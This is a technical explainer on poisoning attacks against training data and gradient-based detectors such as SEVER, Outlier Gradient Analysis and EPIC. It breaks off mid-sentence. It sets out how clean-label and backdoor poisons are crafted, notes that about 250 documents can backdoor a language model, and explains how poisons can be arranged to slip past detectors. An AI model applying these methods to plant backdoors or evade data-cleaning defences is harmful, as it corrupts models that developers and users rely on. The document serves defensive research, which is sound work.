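# Finding poisoned training samples by their gradients, and why one-class SVM detectors miss them

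## Poisoned training data and the task of a detector

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker inserts or alters some training examples so that a model trained on the data misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has corrupted, can be very low. The attacker does not need to break into anything, since many developers collect their data from the open web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domain names that the dataset still pointed to.

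A detector searches the training set for poisoned examples so that the defender can remove them. Some detectors compute each example's gradient, which is roughly how the example would change the model during training, and flag examples with unusual gradients. Others use a general-purpose outlier detector such as the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever falls outside.

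### What attackers put into the data

The crudest way to poison training data is to mislabel some of it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This lowered a logistic regression's accuracy on clean test images from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%.

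A mislabelled example does far more damage if the attacker crafts it carefully. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, adjusted the pixels of a single mislabelled digit to do the most damage to a classifier trained on 100 images. In the runs they showed, that one digit raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Those runs were favourable to the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that, over repeated runs, the same damage took at least 4–6% of the training data. In both cases the drop in accuracy gives the model's owner a fair chance of noticing the attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, classes such attacks as untargeted and distinguishes them from backdoors and attacks on particular inputs, both of which leave ordinary accuracy largely unchanged.

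A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), the trigger was a sticker on a stop sign, such as a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker added pictures of stickered stop signs to the training set with the label "speed limit". This was the target class, the class the attacker wanted the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. The trained system classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It was about as accurate on ordinary pictures as a clean system, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

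The attacker in *BadNets* could also tamper with the training procedure, which Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, would count as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. But an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data alone. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square on 5% of their digit images and relabelled those images as zeros. Their logistic regression still scored 90.10% on clean images, but it classified 98.56% of stamped non-zeros as zeros. In text, the trigger can be as small as the letters "cf", an example Fendley and colleagues mention from early attacks on language models. Later work found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

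Clean-label poison is harder to picture, because nothing about it looks wrong. The label fits the image, and a human checker would approve both. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to make a classifier mistake one particular test image, say a fish, for a dog. They started from an ordinary picture of a dog, $b$, and searched for a picture $p$ that still looks like $b$ but that the network represents internally like the fish, $t$:

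$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations of the network's penultimate layer, and the space of these activations is the feature space. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Because $p$ is labelled as a dog, training moves the decision boundary to put $p$ on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

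With one such image in the training set, the attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each aimed at a different test image, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the setup made the attack easier. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so the model was bound to fit the poisoned image. When they trained every layer, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

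These categories overlap, since an attacker can also build a backdoor without changing any labels. For someone designing a detector, it may be more useful to classify attacks by what the attacker altered. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) divides them into attacks that change only the labels, only the features (the image or text itself), or both. People are good at spotting poison with altered labels but do little better than chance on feature-only poison. Han and colleagues report from the same study that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the feature-only poison.

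### What a defender has to work with

A defence's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the defender had to work with. Gradients and activations come from a trained model, so a gradient detector needs one. The defender can train that model on the suspect data, poison included, or on a clean dataset if one is available. In one test in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained their network on clean images before filtering a set that contained poison. Training on the suspect data is closer to what most practitioners face, but it means the attacker has already had some influence on the model used to detect the poison.

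Many defences also assume that the defender has some samples already verified as clean. Han and colleagues list methods that use 100 such samples, others that use 1,000, and one that uses a fifth of the training data, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) assumes a clean set too small to train an accurate model by itself. This is sensible because a defender with plenty of clean data could train on that alone and discard the rest.

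The trusted samples need to be clean. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned samples into the reference sets of five defences. One defence, which examines the frequency content of images, caught 99.95% of poisons when all 100 reference images were clean but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. Their abstract overstates the finding by extending it to all five defences at under 1% contamination. The contamination levels they report range from 0.8% to 20%, and at 20% one of the methods lost only about nine points of accuracy.

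Han and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the number of poisoned samples nor the class or test image the attacker is targeting. Many simpler filters need an estimate of the poison rate. A filter that discards the most distant 1% of every class cannot catch all the poison if the attacker has corrupted 5% of one class.

The target class matters for a similar reason. Suppose an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, all in one class of 5,000. The poison rate is 1% overall but 10% within that class, so a defender who knows which class to check can search a set with ten times the concentration of poison. But a low overall rate can also mean that a whole class is poisoned. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, affects only 1% of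 the dataset. A method that looks for a deviant minority inside that class has no clean majority to compare it with.

### Filtering, repair and screening

Instead of looking for poisoned samples, a defender can repair the model after training or screen its inputs during use. Two of the methods that Zeng and colleagues tested repair the model by pasting a trigger onto trusted images, keeping the correct labels, and training the model further until it no longer links the trigger to the target class. A defender who screens inputs leaves the model as it is and refuses inputs that seem to carry a trigger.

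Someone who downloads a finished model and never sees the training data can often only repair the model or screen its inputs. This may be why nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training. Filtering requires the training data, and gradient-based filtering usually requires training twice, first to get a model for measuring the gradients and then again on the samples that pass the filter. But filtering also gives the defender a list of suspect samples, which can help trace the source that supplied them. Screening inputs cannot detect the *Poison Frogs* attack, because the attacker does not alter the input at use.

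### Gradients, one sample at a time

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

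Suppose a toy model with a single parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ from an input $x$, and its loss is $(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. If $w = 2$, the prediction for an example with $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ is 6, which is a little high, and the gradient is $2(wx - y)x = 6$. Raising $w$ would increase the loss, so training on this example lowers $w$. For a second example with $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, the prediction is 2, which is too low, and the gradient is −4, so training on it raises $w$.

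In ordinary training the model never follows either push separately. It follows their average, which here is 1. With $n$ examples, parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, the general formula is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is now the model's output for example $i$. The term $g_i$ is the per-sample gradient: the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the model's parameters. An average of 1 gives no hint that one example contributed 6 and the other −4, which is why a detector has to compute the $g_i$ one by one. This is expensive. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network that many of these experiments use, has about 11 million parameters, so each training image yields a gradient with about 11 million entries. Some methods therefore keep only the gradient of the last layer, and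 others differentiate with respect to the input or an activation instead of the parameters.

### Outliers and novelties

The gradient of each training example is a point in gradient space, which has one dimension for each entry in the gradient. Looking for poisoned examples in this space is a form of outlier detection, a much older statistical problem.

*Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In outlier detection, the data being searched already contain outliers, so the method has to work out what is normal from a contaminated set. In novelty detection, the defender learns what is normal from a clean reference set and checks new points against it. A defender with only a suspect dataset is doing outlier detection, but with a hundred trusted images the task becomes novelty detection, which is easier if those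 images really are clean.

The difference matters for backdoors because several hundred images with the same sticker might well cluster. According to scikit-learn, the available outlier methods assume that outliers lie in sparse regions and do not form a dense cluster. Novelties may form one, as long as it is away from the reference data. Peri and colleagues describe an earlier defence that looks for clusters of poisoned samples in feature space, but they add that it does much worse against stronger poisons that share no uniform trigger.

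### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 training samples, 100 of them poisoned, and flags 135.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 77%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that flagged nothing would still classify 900 of the 1,000 samples correctly.

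Precision depends heavily on the poison rate. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often use rates of 1% and 5%. On 50,000 images with 1% poison, the same detector catches 450 of the 500 poisons but also flags 2,475 clean images. Its precision drops to 15%, although its detection rate and false-positive rate have not changed. The term "precision" can also mislead, because Zeng and colleagues, who want a clean subset rather than a list of poisons, apply it to the samples that a method passes as clean. By that measure, the detector in the table has a precision of 99% (855 of 865).

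These figures don't measure whether the attack still works. The defender in the example would train on 865 samples, ten of them poisoned, which may or may not be enough for the attack to succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, researchers put the trigger on test inputs from outside the target class and count how many the model assigns to that class. A clean-label attack on one test image either succeeds or fails, so researchers repeat the whole experiment to get a rate.

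A filter can easily achieve a low attack success rate by discarding most of the data. Han and colleagues tested one filter that did this, and the model trained on the remaining data had an accuracy below 50%. Yet Abad and colleagues found that only 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report accuracy on clean data.

Peri and colleagues also measure the defence success rate, which is the share of attacks that fail once the defence is in place. They count only attacks that succeed against an undefended model, so having no defence scores 0%. Even a useless defence can score higher than that; in one of their tests, removing about a tenth of the data at random scored 12.5%.

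## Why a poisoned sample can stand out by its gradient

A model trained on mostly clean data tends to predict a different label from the one given to a mislabelled example, and a large error produces a long gradient. This length is easy to calculate for the last layer of a classifier.

The last layer multiplies the activations $h$ of the penultimate layer by a matrix of weights $W$. This gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z = Wh$ into probabilities:

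$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_c$, where $c$ is the class on the label. Substituting the softmax gives $\ell = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of this with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Each weight $W_{km}$ affects only the logit $z_k$, at the rate $h_m$, so the chain rule gives

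$$\nabla_W \ell = (p - y)\,h^\top, \qquad \|\nabla_W \ell\| = \|p - y\|\,\|h\|$$

Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for three classes. If the label is class 1, then $p - y$ is (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03), which has a length of about 0.13. If the label is class 3, it is (0.90, 0.07, −0.97), with a length of about 1.33. Since $h$ is the same in both cases, the wrong label makes the gradient more than ten times as long. The two gradients also point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.69 between them, because training on label 1 raises the score for class 1 and training on label 3 lowers it.

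A correctly labeled sample can also have a long gradient. If the model assigns class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to an ambiguous image, the factor $\|p - y\|$ is 0.74 even when class 1 is correct. The other factor, $\|h\|$, does not depend on the label.

### How the signal fades

The wrong label stands out only while the model's prediction contradicts it. Once the model has memorised the image as class 3, its probabilities might be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, and the factor falls to about 0.04, below the 0.13 of the correctly labelled image. The wrong label doesn't stand out at the start of training either, because a model that gives all three classes equal probability has a factor of 0.82 for every example.

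So a detector needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, at which the model has learned the general pattern but not yet the exceptions. The label-error tests in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) include two scores from early in training. EL2N is the length of $p - y$ and GraNd is the length of the gradient, both averaged over ten models trained for only 20 passes through the data. Even a well-chosen checkpoint can miss bad samples that another would reveal. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), the 30th checkpoint revealed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs in CIFAR-10, while the 150th revealed more of the mislabelled trucks.

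Using a different layer doesn't recover a gradient signal that has shrunk as $p$ approaches $y$, because the gradient for any set of parameters $\theta$ is $(\partial z / \partial \theta)^\top (p - y)$ and the error term $p - y$ is the same for every layer. But gradients from earlier layers can distinguish examples that last-layer gradients cannot. Two images with the same label and the same $h$ also have the same $p$, so their last-layer gradients are identical even if a trigger in one of them activated different units in earlier layers.

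Clean-label poison may never produce a long gradient. If an attacker pastes a trigger onto pictures that already belong to the target class, the model can classify them correctly from their ordinary content, so $p$ is close to $y$ from early in training. However, the network represents the *Poison Frogs* images like the fish, so a model that has not yet fitted them would probably predict "fish" and produce long gradients for them for a while.

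### Influence functions

A large gradient shows that a training example pushes hard on the model, but not how that push affects the model's predictions. Influence functions are meant to estimate this effect by predicting how the model would change if someone removed the example and retrained, without doing the retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

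Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give a compact derivation. At the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples, the average gradient is zero. Now change the weight of example $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The new minimum has to satisfy

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\, g_i(\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $d\theta/d\epsilon = -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1$, so

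$$\theta^*_{-i} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i, \qquad \text{change in loss on } q \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

where $q$ is any example whose prediction is of interest. If the second quantity is positive, removing example $i$ would make the prediction for $q$ worse, so example $i$ was helping. The Hessian converts a push into a movement: the same push moves the parameters a long way where the loss is flat and hardly at all where it curves steeply.

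In the one-parameter toy model from the previous section, the formula is accurate for one example and far off for the other. The two examples ($x = 3$, $y = 5$ and $x = 1$, $y = 4$) give a minimum at $w = 1.9$, where their gradients are 4.2 and −4.2 and the Hessian is 10. The formula predicts that removing the second example would move $w$ to 1.69, and retraining gives 1.67. For the first example it predicts 2.11, but retraining gives 4. This error arises because the formula treats the curvature as fixed, when removing the first example takes away 90% of it. A single example rarely supplies that much of the curvature in a large dataset, though a coordinated group of poisons might.

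The main practical obstacle is the Hessian, which has about 120 trillion entries for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, and that the effect of removing one example is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

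Self-influence is the influence of an example on its own loss, $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$. It needs no test data, which makes it attractive for cleaning a dataset. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that mislabelled examples should have high self-influence because each is unique, so nothing else in the data supports its label. After a test on MNIST, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends using self-influence to choose which labels people should check first.

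If the Hessian is replaced by the identity matrix, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so it can shrink in the same way. In a test on part of CIFAR-10, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) found that a defender ranking images by self-influence would have to check 75% of them to find 80% of the mislabelled ones. Checking in random order would do almost as well. The paper attributes this to gradient length, which can be shorter for mislabelled images than for clean ones even when their gradients point in opposite directions.

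Poisoned samples can also be harder to detect than ordinary label errors because there can be many similar ones. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained a model to tell frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set had 150 zeros among about 10,000 other images. When they tested which training images most influenced the prediction for a new zero, existing influence methods consistently failed to rank the training zeros highly. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to a "low-loss penalty". The model predicts the zeros confidently, so their gradients are small and the methods rank them low.

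They renormalise the scores so that a low loss no longer lowers an example's score, which improved the ranking by up to 25 times on a standard measure. On real attacks, their best method often found every poisoned sample without flagging a clean one. But it needs a test input that the attack targets, and the defender first has to find one among the suspected inputs. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows the opposite error. Without normalisation, a mislabelled digit could rank among the examples that most strongly supported a genuine 5 just because its gradient was large.

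### Replacing the Hessian with outlier detection

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, proposed dropping the Hessian altogether. They start from the influence score of a training example $j$, summed over a reference set of examples $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(j) = -\Big(\sum_z g_z\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1} g_j$$

Only the last factor, $g_j$, depends on $j$, so whatever separates harmful training examples from helpful ones must lie in $g_j$. Chhabra and colleagues observe that most training examples help the model and only a small subset harm it. They conclude that some outlier detector, run on the gradients alone, should pick out the harmful examples.

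The first step is correct, but the second is a hypothesis and is described as one in the conference abstract. The product of the two constant factors is a fixed vector, and the score measures how far each gradient points along it. That vector determines which side is harmful. Without it, a detector can find unusual gradients but can't tell whether they lie on the harmful side or the helpful one. A rare but correctly labelled example may well have an unusual gradient and be especially useful for training. A harmful example can also have a gradient close to most of the others. Saying that some suitable detector exists doesn't help much either, because it doesn't specify which one.

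If the reference set is the training set itself, every influence score is zero at a true minimum, because the gradients in the sum cancel, as 4.2 and −4.2 do in the toy model. Chhabra and colleagues computed the competing influence scores on training data in their main experiments. Real networks stop short of a true minimum, so the scores don't vanish, but using training data may have put the competing methods at a disadvantage.

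The score counts an example as harmful if removing it lowers the loss on the reference set. A backdoor barely affects clean accuracy, so its poisoned samples could score as roughly neutral on a clean reference set. An outlier detector might still catch them, but not for the reason given in the argument.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Hessian is worth computing. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, which shares two authors with *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix but kept the reference gradient. In a small non-linear test with 20 mislabelled points out of 200, this simple product of gradients clearly separated the mislabelled points from the normal ones, while scores that used a Hessian did not. Yang and colleagues warn that their Hessian-free method can fail on under-trained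 models, whose gradients are noisy.

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained on 8 × 8 images of digits, though the gains narrowed near convergence. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because Hong and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted the outcome of retraining, while Yang and colleagues mostly needed the scores to have the right sign.

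### The algorithm and isolation forest

The procedure of Chhabra and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a model on the full dataset.
2. Compute the gradient of each training example, in most cases for the last layer only.
3. Run an outlier detector on the gradients and flag a preset number $k$ of examples.
4. Remove the flagged examples and retrain.

Even a last-layer gradient has 51,200 entries on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labelling errors, so the gradients were first compressed with a random projection. Having to choose $k$ is an acknowledged weakness of the method.

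Their main detector is isolation forest, which builds many random trees, each from a small sample of the data. Each branch splits the points at a random value of a randomly chosen coordinate, and the splitting continues until each point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A point far from the others tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd, so the detector flags points with short average paths. Chhabra and colleagues chose it because its running time grows only linearly with the amount of data, it needs little memory, and it can find outliers that no straight boundary separates. They also hoped that the random sampling would help it find the relevant coordinates among thousands. For comparison, they tried flagging the longest gradients, measured by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) or the L2 norm (ordinary length).

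### The two-half-moons test

Chhabra and colleagues first tried the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. They flipped the labels of 20 of the 250 training points, trained a small neural network, and compared the points the detectors flagged with the ones whose labels had been flipped.

| | Outlier-detection accuracy | Test accuracy after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | – | 90% |
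| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| L1 or L2 norm | 98% | 87% |

Only 8% of the points were mislabelled, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 92%. The influence method with an exact Hessian scored 90%, and three standard methods for finding label errors scored 82%, all below that baseline.

Trimming by gradient norm made fewer mistakes than isolation forest but produced a worse model, worse even than no trimming. This may be because the clean points it removed lay near the boundary between the crescents. Such points have long gradients because the model has low confidence in its predictions for them, and they also determine where the boundary goes. But the test set had only 100 points, so the drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% means only three fewer points were classified correctly.

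### Label errors in real images

The larger tests used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the original CIFAR photographs with labels from crowdworkers. CIFAR-10N has three versions. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote of three annotators, "Random" uses one annotator's label, and "Worst" uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one. Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the training images and retrained a ResNet-34, a somewhat deeper version of ResNet-18. The table gives its accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the accuracy for the best of eight competing methods that find and remove suspect examples.

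| Dataset | Wrong labels | Untrimmed | Isolation forest | L1 norm | L2 norm | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 9.03% | 90.87% | 91.36% | 91.86% | 92.21% | 92.07% |
| CIFAR-10N Random | 17.23% | 89.17% | 90.20% | 90.66% | 90.25% | 90.09% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 40.21% | 82.27% | 83.72% | 84.20% | 82.99% | 83.65% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 57.36% | 60.99% | 60.32% | 61.40% | 60.94% |

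Removing images with outlying gradients helped in every case. But isolation forest beat the best competitor by at most 0.11 points and lost to it on the Aggregate labels. One of the two norms came first each time, but which one varied, so a defender would not have known in advance which to use. The ranking also depends on how much data the defender removes. With a removal budget of 2.5% on the Worst labels, an older influence method reached 84.51%, slightly ahead of all three gradient detectors.

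These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, and a large share of the bad labels must have remained in the data. With the Worst labels, about 20,000 images were mislabeled, and the method removed 2,500 images.

Chhabra and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a subset of ImageNet, a larger photo collection. Isolation forest raised accuracy from 49.2% to 50.3%, and the L1 norm raised it to 51.5%. They also flipped 20% of the labels in four text-classification tasks and fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on the 70% of examples that each method rated best. Isolation forest gave the best results on three tasks and roughly tied for first on the fourth. It also scored perfectly at matching test prompts to training prompts of the same type for the language model Llama 2, but they fitted a separate forest to each known type, so the task was different from finding bad data in an unsorted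 set.

None of these bad labels came from an attacker. Crowdworkers make mistakes on images that are hard to classify, and random flips contradict each other, so a model is slow to learn both kinds of error and their gradients stay large. An attacker can choose examples that all reinforce the same pattern, as in a backdoor, and the model may fit them quickly. The results are good evidence that outlying gradients can reveal label errors, but only indirect evidence that they reveal poison.

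The appendices of *Outlier Gradient Analysis* include a one-class SVM in only one experiment, which used US census data with training and test sets from different years, different states or both. Chhabra and colleagues gave the SVM the test samples as examples of normal data, which makes the task closer to novelty detection. The SVM came first in two of the three settings, scoring 0.806 against isolation forest's 0.789 when the state changed, and fell just behind two self-influence methods when only the year changed. They did not try it on the mislabelled images, where the only outlier detectors they compared were isolation forest and the two norms.

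## Scoring gradients by direction, length and isolation

Gradient length and isolation forest, the detectors behind outlier gradient analysis, look for samples that are individually unusual. But poisoned samples also have to work together, because they move the model only if their gradients add up to a push that the clean samples don't cancel. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues first published a detector based on this requirement in 2018 (*Sever*, 2019). They reasoned that outliers can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point systematically in one direction, and that this direction should be visible in the gradients of the whole dataset.

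### SEVER: looking for a shared direction

SEVER wraps around an ordinary training procedure:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute every sample's gradient $g_i$ at the trained parameters.
3. Centre the gradients by subtracting their average, $\bar g$.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred gradients vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient per row.
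5. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove samples with the highest scores, retrain on the rest and repeat.

Suppose there are ten gradients with two entries each. Eight are clean: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each occurring twice. The other two are poisoned, and both are (3, 3). The average is (0.6, 0.6). It would be zero at a minimum of the training loss, so this model has not quite finished training. The centred gradients vary most along the diagonal, so $v$ is (1, 1) scaled to length 1.

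| Gradient | Copies | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | (−1.6, −0.6) | 2.42 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | (−0.6, −1.6) | 2.42 |
| (3, 3), poisoned | 2 | (2.4, 2.4) | 11.52 |

The scores add up to 32.8, including 23.04 from the two poisons. The total along the other diagonal is 4, all from clean samples.

If the poisons point in opposite directions, at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), SEVER catches them even more easily. The average is now zero and $v$ stays on the same diagonal. Both poisons score 18, because squaring removes the sign, while every clean sample scores 0.5. But these two poisons would do little harm because they cancel each other. SEVER also catches poisons at right angles, at (3, 3) and (3, −3), which score 9 while no clean sample scores more than 1.

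With more than two dimensions, however, an attacker can hide poisons by pointing their gradients in different directions. Suppose the gradients have four entries, the clean samples vary only in the first two, and each clean gradient occurs ten times instead of twice. The two poisons still have length 4.24. If both point along the third axis, $v$ does too, and they score about 16.3 while the clean samples score 0.04. If one points along the third axis and the other along the fourth, the variation along each of those axes is smaller than the variation the clean samples produce in the first two. Then $v$ lies in the plane of the clean gradients, both poisons score zero, and SEVER starts by removing clean samples.

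Length alone would have been enough to find the poisons in all of these examples, but it works much less well when a gradient has many entries. Suppose a clean gradient has 400 independent entries, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its length is about 20, give or take 0.7. Adding a shared component of 3 to every poisoned gradient raises the typical length to about 20.2, well within the normal spread. Along the shared direction, however, most clean gradients lie between −1 and 1 and the poisons lie around 3. With enough samples to locate that direction, SEVER can separate the two groups far better than length can.

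### What SEVER guarantees

The guarantee holds against an attacker who can inspect the dataset and replace any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. It requires that the gradients of the remaining good samples have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, at every parameter setting the model could reach, and that their average be within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true gradient, which is the average over the whole distribution of clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SEVER then returns, with probability at least 9/10, a model at which the true gradient is close to zero. The remaining error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus any error the training procedure already had.

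The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound. This was the main theoretical advance, since most simple methods get worse as dimensions are added. But a larger model needs more data to satisfy the bound's assumptions.

SEVER's guarantee requires removing samples at random, each with a probability proportional to its score, and stopping once the total score falls below a threshold set by $\sigma$. In the ten-gradient example, the first round would remove both poisoned samples and, on average, 0.85 clean samples.

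None of this guarantees a detection rate. SEVER may leave poison in the data as long as the poison no longer moves the model far from a good fit to clean data. A gradient near zero guarantees a good fit only if the loss is convex, as in linear regression, and a neural network's loss is not. A backdoor hardly changes the loss on clean data, so a model could satisfy SEVER's guarantee and still contain one.

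### Spam and drug design

For the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed fraction of the samples in each of a fixed number of rounds. They tested it on only two models, both linear. One was a spam filter, an ordinary two-class SVM trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus. The other was a ridge regression that predicted protein activity for drug design, trained on 3,084 samples. The baselines included filtering samples by gradient length (with and without centring), by loss, and by distance from the average input.

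| Task | Outliers added | Error without outliers | SEVER | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (test error) | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

The spam figure for SEVER is its worst result across all the attacks tested. In the drug design experiment, the outliers were made specifically to fool the baselines, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but SEVER's error stayed fairly low even when the attack was tuned against SEVER itself. Most baselines did worse in that experiment than removing nothing, because they mainly removed good samples, which gave the outliers more weight.

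SEVER also removed a lot of good data. In the regression experiments it ran for four rounds, and with 10% outliers each round removed 5% of the samples. In total it removed nearly twice as many samples as there were outliers, so it must have discarded at least a tenth of the clean data, however accurate its scores were.

With 3% outliers in the spam data, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53% because the model classified some of the poison correctly in the first round. An SVM's loss is zero for a sample that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so the sample's gradient is also zero and SEVER can't detect it from its score. After SEVER removed other outliers and retrained the model, the model misclassified these samples and their scores rose sharply. The problem affected 6 of 48 attacks, and a third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six.

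Diakonikolas and colleagues also acknowledge that clean data often vary strongly in a few directions, so the top direction may have nothing to do with poison. The four-entry example shows this weakness on a small scale.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that methods with guarantees of this kind rely on conditions that rarely hold when the attacker also tries to avoid detection. Such an attacker can use more poisoned samples and make each one less extreme. They add that most defences for regression assume a known poison rate, and that a wrong estimate can harm the model even if the data are clean. The practical version of SEVER has this problem, since its removal fraction was calculated from the true share of outliers.

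### EPIC: looking for isolated samples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) starts from nearly the opposite observation. It found that in clean-label attacks on a single test image, such as *Poison Frogs*, the effective poisons have gradients unlike those of other samples and unlike each other's. Its method, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), removes such samples during training.

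The attacks they consider all try, directly or indirectly, to make the poisons imitate one particular gradient, the one that the target image $x_t$ would produce if it carried the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$:

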